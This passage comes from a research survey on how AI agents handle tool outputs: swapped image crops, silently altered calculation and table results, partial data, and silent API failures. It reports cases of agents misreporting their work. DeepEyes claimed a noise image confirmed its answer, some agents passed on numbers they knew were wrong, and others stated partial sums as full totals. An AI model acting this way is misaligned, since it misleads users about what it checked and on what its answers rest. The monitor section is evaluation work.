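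The first bracket is the call's total effect on the answer. The second is the effect of the same call when the crop was irrelevant. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effect that depended on what the crop showed. Since *g*(before) cancels, this difference equals *g*(real crop) − *g*(random crop).

Suppose the blurred character on the number plate is really a 3. Before zooming, the model gives 8 a probability of 50% and 3 a probability of 40%, so the gap (3's probability minus 8's) is −0.10. With a crop of the plate, 3 rises to 75% and 8 falls to 20%, a gap of 0.55. With a crop of the pavement, 3 gets 50% and 8 gets 40%, a gap of 0.10. The plate crop raises the gap by 0.65, but the pavement crop raises it by 0.20 without showing the plate, so the VEG is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45.

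On V*, a call by DeepEyes raised the gap by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with a random crop, so a random crop produced about 87% of the improvement. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all the improvement depended on the real crop. For Mini-o3 they were 0.113 and 0.051, so a random crop produced about 45% of the improvement.

Qwen3-VL-8B often zoomed when it didn't need to. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, and the crop changed almost nothing. In the remaining calls, the average VEG was 0.55, a very large effect. On questions it got wrong, its VEG averaged −0.20, meaning the real crop pushed it further from the correct answer than a random piece of the photograph did. Presumably it had cropped a misleading region or misread the right one. This is the closest the study comes to the problem of ambiguous results, but sorting questions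 by outcome exaggerates the effect, because a misleading crop also makes a wrong final answer more likely.

Mini-o3, a model built for long visual searches, got less from each additional crop. Its average VEG was 0.104 for the first call, 0.070 for the second, 0.032 for the third and 0.011 after that. The share of calls that were clearly harmful rose from 11% to 21%. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that repetition itself makes crops less useful, because a model makes its later calls mostly on questions it couldn't resolve with the earlier ones.

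An agent can't use VEG to decide whether to look again. Calculating it requires the correct answer, which the agent doesn't have, and the model's internal probabilities, which aren't available for most closed models.

### Which trajectories produce the gains

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort trajectories into four groups. In "no call", the model never called the tool. In "calling without looking", either the gap was above 0.95 before the first call or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. In "looking without planning", at least one crop helped, but the model either kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. They call the rest "calibrated".

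| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The calibrated group produced most of the benefit. Tools added 6.9 points to Qwen3-VL-8B's score on V*. The calibrated group contributed 7.6 points, while the other groups together reduced the score by 0.7. In trajectories labelled "calling without looking", the model had already stated its final answer in its reasoning before the call in about 58% of cases, compared with 28% in the calibrated group. Wang and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only the final answer produces both bad habits.

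The label "calling without looking" is misleading for many of the trajectories it covers. A model that is already right and confident can look carefully at a crop and keep the same answer. Its VEG is then close to zero, because VEG measures whether the answer changes, not whether the model attends to the picture. The label applies to Qwen3-VL-8B's trajectories on 70.7% of the V* questions, but when the same model was given random crops, it kept calling to the limit on 59.2% of them. At least 29.9% of the questions must therefore belong to both sets. On those questions, the real crop made no difference to the answer, so much of the zooming was unnecessary, but the model was still looking at the crops, since it didn't simply accept a random one.

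The label fits DeepEyes better. It answered after a single crop, regardless of what the crop contained, and even its best crops had very little effect on the answer.

### Could the agent have answered without the tool?

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, examined whether agents needed the tool results they received, leaving the results unaltered. They tested two open agents that write code, Thyme and DeepEyesV2 (a successor to DeepEyes), on fifteen benchmarks covering photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics. Their opening example is also a question about what a glove is made of. The agent wrote a Python program that loaded the photograph and displayed it again without cropping or enlarging it, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

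Guo and colleagues reran each agent with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate model without tools, using examples from DeepEyesV2's training set rewritten to remove the tool calls. For DeepEyesV2, 93.2% of the problems it solved with tools were also solved by at least one of these alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

Both figures need careful reading. Two alternatives have two chances to solve each problem, and one of them is a different model. When DeepEyesV2 is compared only with itself with tools switched off, the benchmark results from Guo and colleagues give an overlap of about 85%. The overlap falls to about 57% on MathVision, a set of hard mathematics problems, and to about 54% on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning. Thyme called a tool on only about 3% of questions, so its 96.0% mostly compares one set of answers produced without tools with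 another.

For questions on which an agent called a tool, Guo and colleagues compared its answer with the one it gave when it could not use tools, and counted four outcomes. A correct answer is preserved if the agent is right both times, and an error is unrepaired if it is wrong both times. The tool call corrects an answer if the agent is right only with tools, and harms it if the agent is right only without them.

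| Agent | Preserved | Unrepaired | Corrected | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Corrections and harms almost cancel out. Some of both are probably chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Thyme's results suggest that chance can switch about a tenth of answers between right and wrong. That share of its mathematics answers switched in the editing experiments described below, which change only tool calls and their results, even though Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of the mathematics questions.

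Tools help more when the question requires a closer look and the model is strong. *VisualNeedle* counts the same two kinds of change on its 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes. A crop tool turned 129 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 75 and 20. For Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, they were 26 and 17, nearly as balanced as the counts Guo and colleagues found.

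Guo and colleagues also examined what each tool call contributed. They used another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to read the trajectories and judge whether each output was new, whether it was correct and whether the agent had used it properly. People checked a random 40% of the labels and broadly agreed with them. The most common label for DeepEyesV2 was redundant confirmation, meaning the output mainly repeated what the agent had already concluded. This label applied to 63.6% of its calls on printed text, 56.6% on charts and 47.7% on mathematics.

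On photographs, by contrast, 63.7% of DeepEyesV2's calls failed or contributed nothing, such as when a program returned an empty or unusable picture. These calls come closest to cases where an agent should try again or change method. Even the calls that the judge counted as genuine contributions were often unnecessary, since DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of those questions without tools.

### The call or the result?

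A tool call adds the agent's program and its result to the transcript. Guo and colleagues separated the two by editing finished trajectories and having the agent answer again. One edit kept the program but replaced the result with an empty placeholder, while the other deleted the program and kept the result.

On 90.0% of questions about photographs, removing the tool results did not change whether DeepEyesV2 answered correctly. Removing the programs lowered that figure to 82.8%, about the same as with no tools at all. The agent's answers therefore depended more on the code it wrote than on the results it got back, probably because the code contains some of its reasoning. On a geometry problem, for instance, the code may set out the whole solution. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, removing the results lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 48.0%, and removing the programs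 lowered it to 40.2%.

Thyme showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 99.4% agreement on photographs with only the result and 99.2% with only the program. Most of its trajectories contained no call, so the edits had nothing to remove from them and high agreement was almost guaranteed.

*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* reports a similar finding for training. Across six benchmarks, models trained on trajectories in which a short line of text replaced every returned image did as well as or better than models trained with the images. The paper proposes that most of the benefit comes from the text a model writes when it calls a tool. This agrees with the large improvement DeepEyes showed after random crops. Deciding where to look and what to look for may help a model think, even if it then sees nothing new.

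### What unchanged accuracy can show

An agent's score can stay high with bad crops even if the agent doesn't ignore what its tools return. Thyme is the clearest example, since it rarely called a tool. The choice of questions matters as much. *VisualNeedle* ran its black-crop test on nine models and used V* for comparison. On V*, the models scored between 92% and 97% with real crops and between 76% and 87% with black crops. With only the question and no photograph, they scored between 32% and 46%. The original photograph was therefore enough to answer most of the questions.

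The original photograph is seldom enough to answer VisualNeedle's own questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.0% with real crops, 12.0% with black ones, and 16.3% with the whole picture and no tool. The model therefore seems to rely entirely on its crops on VisualNeedle, but fairly little on the other benchmark.

An agent that gets a useless crop is being sensible if it answers from a clear original. If the user's photograph shows all seven characters of a number plate sharply, a crop of the pavement is no reason to doubt them. Researchers therefore need questions that the agent can't answer from the original to find out whether it neglects its crops. For DeepEyes, VisualProbe comes closer to this than V* does, because the model fails more than half of the questions without tools. It scored 42.9% without tools, 42.9% with real crops and 44.2% with random ones. Real crops should have helped if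 DeepEyes could use them, so their failure to raise the score is much stronger evidence of neglect than its steady score on V*.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether an agent honestly describes how it reached its answer. When DeepEyes received an image of noise and wrote that the glove was indeed smooth, it may well have based its answer on a fair view of the original photograph. But a user who read the transcript would believe that the agent had checked the answer with a closer look. The Qwen model that reported a technical problem gave the same answer and described its source more accurately.

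### How Codex and Claude Code inspect images

Both sets of swapped-crop experiments gave models a ready-made zoom tool or tested small open models. Closed models readily take more crops when they have such a tool. On VisualNeedle, with real crops, GPT-5.4 made 11.1 calls per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 3.7, and Qwen3-VL-235B made 1.6. GPT-5.4 made more calls than Gemini but was less accurate, scoring 31.2% to Gemini's 56.0%.

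*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of full coding agents' habits. The researchers gave three closed agents 500 visual puzzles, such as moving a figure through a grid or ringing the second largest circle. For each puzzle, the agent received a picture and an instruction and had to write a program that drew a video of the solution. The researchers did not alter any tool results. They logged every tool call and sorted them by purpose.

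Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, looked at the picture, took a few measurements and usually wrote the whole program in one go. It made 3.2 calls per task and checked its finished video on 13.8% of tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5.1, made 9.2 calls per task and checked its video on 94.0% of tasks. It typically viewed and measured the picture, wrote the program, and looked at what the program had drawn. In the last third of its sessions, 56% of its calls opened an image.

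Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened the picture itself on only 2% of tasks. Instead, it examined the pixels with scripts, an average of 17 times per task, and revised its program as it went.

The agents' overall scores were similar despite these habits. Codex averaged 0.923 out of 1, Claude Code 0.894 and Gemini CLI 0.893. The comparison can't show whether checking helps, because each agent runs a different model, and a strong model that skips the check may still beat a weaker one that makes it. The pictures also suit an agent that works in one pass, because they have flat colours and exact shapes that a program can measure precisely, with few unclear results.

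Taking more measurements may help on some tasks. On the five that asked for the largest angle in a triangle, Codex scored 0.2, Claude Code 0.6 and Gemini CLI 1.0, and the agents that took more measurements scored higher. Five tasks are too few to prove that measuring helps, but it is plausible, because a model can misjudge by eye which of three similar angles is largest, and a script can measure them.

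The agents do seem to make more calls when a task is difficult. Claude Code averaged 0.843 on the quarter of tasks where it made the most calls, which is below its overall average, and Gemini CLI averaged 0.819 on the quarter where it made the most. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents probe and revise more on hard tasks. The ActiveVision results also support this, since Codex, with the older GPT-5.5, made about ten times as many calls per item there as on these puzzles.

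A high rate of checking doesn't show how well an agent examined its results. Claude Code mistakenly approved its maze route in ActiveVision, and a log like the one Luo and colleagues kept would count that as a check.

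## Do agents notice when code or data tools return something plausible but wrong?

*Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) began testing whether agents notice wrong figures from tools, and later studies show that agents often pass these figures on. Such errors should be easier to catch than the swapped image crops, which agents had to judge by eye, because an agent can repeat a calculation or read the rows behind it.

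*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) presents ToxicBench, a set of questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. The agent calls a tool that runs Python or a database query, and the call succeeds. A proxy program then edits the result before the agent sees it. In one example, the tool finds that Store B led with $450,000, and the proxy changes the name to Store A. Other edits multiply a total, swap the treatment and control groups of a trial, or supply an outdated description of a column. The edited results are wrong rather than ambiguous, and nothing marks them as wrong. The source table never changes, so the agent can still find the right answer by reading the rows.

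On 118 tasks, GPT agents in three common frameworks answered 92% to 99% correctly when tools returned real results and 59% to 67% correctly when the results were altered. The largest tables had 12 rows, so the agents could often have checked a result with one more call. The drop of 26 to 39 points probably understates the effect, because in 14% to 26% of the runs no altered result reached the agent.

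Tao and Yin compared three models on a smaller set of 58 tasks. The scores below are averages over the three frameworks. The "accepted unchecked" columns give the share of runs with an altered result in which the agent adopted the wrong answer without checking or questioning it.

| Model | Numbers: correct, real → altered | Numbers: accepted unchecked | Labels and sources: correct, real → altered | Labels and sources: accepted unchecked |
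|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% → 49% | 62% | 100% → 65% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% → 78% | 20% | 94% → 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86% → 53% | 40% | 100% → 67% | 35% |

The agents made a relevant check in 67% of the runs with outdated column descriptions, but in only about 20% of the runs with multiplied totals or swapped labels. The most obvious check, whether the number looks reasonable, also doesn't catch a swapped label. The $450,000 in the store example is a real amount from the table, so the agent has to go back to the row to see which store it belongs to.

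### Checking with the same faulty tool

An agent that gives the wrong answer may have accepted the first result without checking it, checked it and received more bad data, or found the correct figure and still chosen the wrong one. The final answer looks the same in each case, so Tao and Yin examined the calls each agent made after the altered result.

Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the 118 tasks through a proxy that altered only one result per task. A single attempt got 89% right. A second attempt that started from scratch, with no instruction to check anything, got 100% right. A second attempt that was given the first answer and told to verify it got 90% right, or 97% with a checklist of common errors. Starting again probably worked because the tool was no longer faulty by the second attempt. The gap between starting again and verifying may not be real, though. On 20 tasks that people also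 graded, the verified answers were all correct, but the automatic scorer had passed only 80% of them.

In a harsher version, the proxy could keep altering results throughout the task. Altered results reached the agent in 1,054 runs, and in 101 of these the agent made a relevant check but still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of the 101, every check also returned altered data. The other 23 runs included at least one unaltered result, but an automatic comparison found the correct answer in only one of them. ToxicBench therefore offers very little evidence that agents find the correct figure and then reject it. Most of the checks failed because they used the same faulty tool.

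Tao and Yin tested whether an agent notices plausible but wrong results, using 24 questions about three public tables. After a wrong first result, the agent either started again or reviewed its earlier work. If it then had real data, 95 of 96 attempts were correct, but none were correct if the data was still fully altered.

### When the model could have done the sum itself

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a code interpreter. They gave 14 models 300 calculations, such as a logarithm or a long division. Each model wrote and ran a program, and the harness changed every number the program printed. The changed number was too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and in half the problems it also had the wrong sign. Running the program again could not help, since the harness changed that output too.

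On average, the models solved 85.3% of the problems with no tool. When the program's output was altered, they reported the wrong number in 35.5% of cases, and in 33.5% of cases on problems they had solved without the tool. Even when the output was off by a factor of between 2 and 101, they reported it 24.5% of the time. With the smaller errors, the rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 8.3%.

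Many agents made extra calls when the output was wrong, which suggests they had noticed something. In some reasoning traces, the agent questioned the output and mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the altered number with no warning. These are clearer examples than any in ToxicBench of an agent choosing a wrong answer when it has the right one.

An agent is normally right to trust a program over its own arithmetic, because programs make far fewer arithmetic mistakes than language models do. An agent that overruled its code interpreter whenever they disagreed would probably do worse in ordinary use. However, a rough estimate is enough to expose a reversed sign or a hundredfold error, and the models did adopt fewer of the results with reversed signs.

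*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures the opposite mistake, ignoring a tool result that the agent should use. It gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool, in fields such as finance and medicine. The tool returned a value that differed from the one a model was likely to remember, and the benchmark counted the tool's value as correct. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result properly on 86.3% of the questions. In most failures, the model never called the tool. Seventeen models ignored a returned value on less than 6% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B did so on 30.4%.

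When a tool result contradicts the model's own answer, the model should accept the result in ToolFailBench but reject it in the code interpreter test. GPT-5.4-mini ignored only 5.5% of the results in ToolFailBench, but it adopted 48.8% of the altered results in the code interpreter test. An agent can't tell from the contradiction alone whether the tool or its own answer is wrong, but the type of question may help, because a remembered share price goes out of date and the product of two numbers doesn't.

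Agents make some use of this difference. In a web-search version of the test, Yang, Song and colleagues found that models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly. Even for facts that never change, the false results overrode more than half of the answers that models had got right without searching. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results. Four newer and larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted roughly half of the plausible false answers in searches, though the researchers did not run these four on the code interpreter test.

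### Incomplete data

A tool can also return true data with part of it missing. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built 30 tasks that use real files, databases and a local web server, then made one tool in each task fail. There were nine kinds of failure, including timeouts, refused permissions, garbled output and a read that returned only some of the rows. Each task had another route to the answer. Over 2,100 runs, the four agents recovered as follows:

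| Agent | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Many of the answers in the last column, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrications, were not invented. In one run, a tool returned half of a sales table. The agent added up those rows correctly but reported the sum as "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the real total was $48,750. It had no basis for saying that the sum covered all rows.

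Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs when data was incomplete, a higher rate than for any other kind of failure. When permission was refused, they fabricated in 15.3% of runs and gave an honest report or no result in 78.1%. To test whether the returned content caused the difference, the researchers kept the failure at the same point in each task and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit refusal.

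Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated less often after many retries than after few. When a call failed visibly and permanently, agents that retried it at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for those that retried it three or more times. When a call returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated it at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The researchers conclude that fabrication begins when an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it, which they call "silent ingestion".

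The retry counts support this only indirectly. Agents that kept retrying were also less often correct (10.9%, compared with 45.1%), but many of them faced refusals that no retry could overcome and that gave them little from which to build a false answer. With partial data, the same call would have returned faulty data again, so agents could check only by using a different tool, and not repeating the call doesn't necessarily mean they failed to check.

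A further experiment gives the explanation better support. When the researchers removed the reasoning that agents wrote before each action, the rate of fabrication after receiving partial data rose from 38% to 52%, while the overall rate of correct answers barely changed. Some agents had evidently been catching incomplete data by reasoning about it when it arrived.

### A monitor that checks the answer

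Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a second model that watches the agent and can send it corrections. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step for problems such as repeating a hopeless call. Before the agent finishes, the monitor checks its answer in stages:

1. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and objects if none of them is there.
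2. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the program recomputes the figure from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection from the first stage, so that a correct total doesn't count as invented.
4. In the remaining cases, the monitoring model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

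An objection gives the agent one chance to revise and resubmit, but doesn't block the answer. An earlier version, which only asked the monitoring model whether an answer looked fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, as its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points while its fabrications fell by 6.9. The monitor was weakest after partial data, where agents most needed it, and fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared to activate it. Even an active monitor would have accepted the $32,000 total, because recomputing it from the same half of the table gives the same sum.

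### Do error messages keep agents honest?

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared loud tool failures, which return an error message, with silent ones, which don't. Six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, worked through 24 tasks such as booking travel or trading shares. The loud failures were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the silent failure, the call succeeded but the harness altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

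The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud failure, 58.8% with a silent failure, and 26.8% where the call had worked correctly. Some of the reports in the silent-failure trials may therefore have been unrelated to the altered value. The rate was between 91% and 92% for each of the three loud failures, although they required quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a result.

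More reasoning did not help agents notice these failures. In Kraishan's study, the reasoning model in each pair treated fewer failures as problems than its sibling, by 9.3 percentage points on average, though it changed its next action more often. This seems to conflict with what Kaynar and colleagues found when they removed written reasoning, but they compared the same model with and without it, while Kraishan compared models trained in different ways. Kraishan also counted only doubts that the agent wrote down, so a model that noticed a problem without writing it down counted as missing it.

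*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks where it had to call a tool for a value it could not know, such as a fictional account balance. Every call returned something unusable. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. No answers were dishonest when the result carried an error status. When the status was "ok", 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the value was redacted, 23.3% if it was garbled, 18.6% if it was out of date and 8.1% if the result was empty.

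The highest fabrication figures include cases where the agent repeats the unusable content as its answer, which is less misleading than inventing one. Someone who reads that their balance is "#Zx!!" will realize something has gone wrong, unlike someone who receives an invented sum.

An error status doesn't fully explain the results either, because only 3.5% of answers were dishonest when the tool cut its output off before the value, even though the status was still "ok". In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues that varied the returned content, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after an explicit refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. Both studies fit a more general explanation, that agents go wrong mainly when a result contains something that could pass for an answer. An error message usually comes without such content, and a capable model then reports the failure.

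Instructions helped when they gave the agent a way to report a failure. Sethi and colleagues required the agent to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed what counts as failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the agent to verify the result, without naming an alternative to answering, reduced them only to 6.5%. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a failed tool. But their test contained only unusable results, so it doesn't show how often the new instruction would make an agent reject good data.

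Instructions to check for problems probably help less when results look right. In Kraishan's trials, two Claude models detected about 60% of silent failures whether or not they were asked to check each result. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never invent values, which reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data. An agent that treats partial data as complete will mark the retrieval as successful.

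### Tools that hide their limits

In the experiments so far, researchers created the faults. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) instead looked for existing faults in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. Their definition of a silent failure includes both ambiguous and incomplete results. In their example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and an agent presents them as "the records".

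The researchers searched the documentation for likely failures, had an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite try them, and reviewed 198 test cases for 15 biological databases by hand. They confirmed 91 failures, of which 52 were in the database's API, the interface through which programs query it, and 25 were in the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. Because the researchers chose cases where they expected trouble, 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary queries. They traced few failures to the agent, but that may reflect where they looked.

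Some of these cases are fully ambiguous. For some clinical trials, the ClinicalTrials.gov tool reported success and returned an empty list of outcomes. The website shows "No Results Posted" for those trials, but the agent cannot tell whether the trial has no results or the tool left them out. Expression Atlas, a database of gene activity, returned values without the unit of measurement. Other results were incomplete. For example, searches of EMDB, an archive of molecular structures, stopped at 1,000 records although the archive holds more than 61,000.

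In a few cases the agent misread a result even though it had the information needed to interpret it. ChIP-Atlas, a database of how proteins bind to DNA, scores each finding as −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where a smaller *q* means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 therefore means that *q* is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the agent took it for a raw count, although the formula was in the tool's documentation.

If a tool returns 1,000 of 10,000 records without giving the total, the agent can't know that 9,000 are missing. It could still suspect a limit from the round number, ask for the next page, or report that the search "returned 1,000 records" without claiming that these are all of them. The tool's designers could prevent the problem more reliably by including the total. Tools can also change after an agent's developers have tested them. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, traces silent errors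 to changes in business data or software versions.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) examine tool failures and model errors separately. They sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently in at least one way. Ten ignored a misspelled filter and returned the unfiltered count, which in one case was 691 times too large. In tests on a simulated catalogue with similar faults, seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of runs.

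When an API ignores part of a query, the count it returns can look normal, but a few more queries can reveal the error. Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard that runs such a check for every condition in a query. Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples and the agent asks how many came from women. If the API ignores the condition on sex, it returns 120. SilentGuard then asks for liver samples that did not come from women, and the API again returns 120. The two counts should add up to 120, but they add up to 240, so the API must have mishandled a condition.

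When the harness only warned the models that a count had failed the check, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. The models were more responsible for these errors than when the tool hid the fault, but the instructions also contributed. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2% on average, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the failed count, they fell to 1.7%. For three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, the full system cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%, mostly by declining to answer rather than by finding the correct count.

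A simpler check worked as well as SilentGuard on real APIs. The researchers gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name for each of nine APIs, and 89.8% of the answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and rejecting any query that used a parameter not on the API's published list reduced it to 21.0%. Five of the 15 APIs in the survey already reject unknown filters with an error message.

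## What makes an agent stop calling tools?

After each tool result, an agent either makes another call or gives its answer. Another call is worth making when the chance that it corrects a wrong answer exceeds the chance that it makes a right answer wrong by enough to offset the penalty for the call. If a right answer earns one point and each call deducts 0.05 points, the difference must be more than five percentage points.

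Suppose the agent with the half-legible number plate is about to answer that the fourth character is an 8. There is a 12% chance that 8 is wrong and a new crop will correct it, and a 3% chance that 8 is right and the new crop will make the agent switch to 3. With a penalty of 0.05 for making the call, its value is 0.12 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.04, so the agent should make it. If the agent has already cropped from the original file, another crop adds no pixels, and the chance of a correction might fall to 4%. The call's value would then be 0.04 − 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the agent should stop.

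The chance that a call corrects the current answer can't be larger than the chance that the answer is wrong. An agent that is rightly 96% sure can therefore gain at most 0.04 from a call, which is less than the penalty for making it. The calculation also has to include the agent's later actions, because a crop that settles nothing may still show where to crop next. It also treats every answer as right or wrong, but if the user prefers "3 or 8" to a wrong number, a call that replaces a confident mistake with a report of the ambiguity has value too.

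### How well do models judge the value of a call?

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a call in much the same way, as the chance of a right final answer if the agent makes the call minus the chance if it skips it. The researchers measured the immediate effect of 15,782 calls by Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model with six image tools, including cropping, text recognition and object detection. They used real tool results and made the model pick an answer just before and just after each call. The call turned a wrong answer right in 11.8% of cases and a right answer wrong in 9.9%, and the model's choice stayed the same in the other 78.3%. The average call therefore raised the chance of a right answer by about 0.02, which is less than a penalty of 0.05 per call.

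Some of those calls were worth making, but the model was bad at picking them out. When asked to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question instead of 2.73, and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. A small, separate classifier that read the transcript and blocked unpromising calls reduced the number to 1.02 and raised accuracy to 72.5%. That classifier was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, and a version trained on other questions saved as many calls but left accuracy about the same. Much of the classifier's skill came from a simple cue, since a version given only the model's choice of tool reached 72.1%.

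A tool call can do harm because models rely on what the tool returns. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues showed the model photographs of objects and a false report that a detector had found no such object. The model gave a probability of 0.14 that the object was visible, compared with 0.99 when the report was true. Telling the model to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the probability to 0.46.

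*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with a web search tool and a calculator. On a task that asked for descriptions of named entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Choosing the better of the no-search and forced-search answers for each question would have scored 0.94. That score relies on hindsight and counts some lucky answers, so no agent could reach it in practice, but it shows that searching helped on some questions and hurt on others.

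Wu and colleagues also found that a model's statements about needing help do not reliably predict whether it calls the tool. For most of the open models, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations predicted need better than those statements did. Predicting whether a call would help was much harder. Need depends only on the model and the question, but the benefit of a call also depends on the tool's output and how well the model uses it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also trains a classifier on internal activations to predict need. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instead trains models to estimate, before answering, how likely the current evidence is to give a right answer. This estimates the value of stopping now, but an agent also needs to estimate the value of continuing.

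### Agents that know a source has failed

An agent might keep calling a useless tool because it thinks the results are good, because it expects the next one to be better, or for some other reason. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Their October study covers text retrieval, not code or images, and most of its bad results are irrelevant rather than ambiguous.

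The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was to search a collection of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword in the current article, or submit an answer. The researchers made the tools fail by returning a paragraph from another question's collection. In one condition the tools failed every time. In three others they gave one, two or three bad results and then recovered. In the fifth they worked for two results and then failed, and in the sixth they never failed. An agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss questions it could have answered once the tools recovered, while one that never gave up would use all eight actions even when the tools didn't recover.

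At each step the researchers recorded the agent's judgment, its beliefs and its action separately. For the judgment, they asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether the last result was useful or useless, then discarded the copy so the question could not influence the run. They collected beliefs from three small models, using another copy to ask the agent how likely it was to succeed if it continued and if it answered now. The action was what the agent did next.

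The agents' judgments were accurate. Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tools' results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The models weren't just calling everything useless, because all but one called a paragraph with the needed facts useful at least 77% of the time when they first retrieved it. (The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time.)

Yet the agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122 and the larger Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. On the rest, they generally kept searching until they ran out of actions. In a run where the harness forced an answer after five such judgments, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered 114 of them correctly. When it wasn't forced to answer, it answered only one of the same questions.

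For the three small models, Zhang and colleagues compared answering at that point with continuing. Qwen3-8B would have been right 14.9% of the time if it had answered, but was right 1.3% of the time when it continued. Continuing therefore had a value of about −0.14, not counting the two or three extra calls. The better choice was less obvious to the agent, which had no way of knowing that tools that had failed five times never recovered in this comparison.

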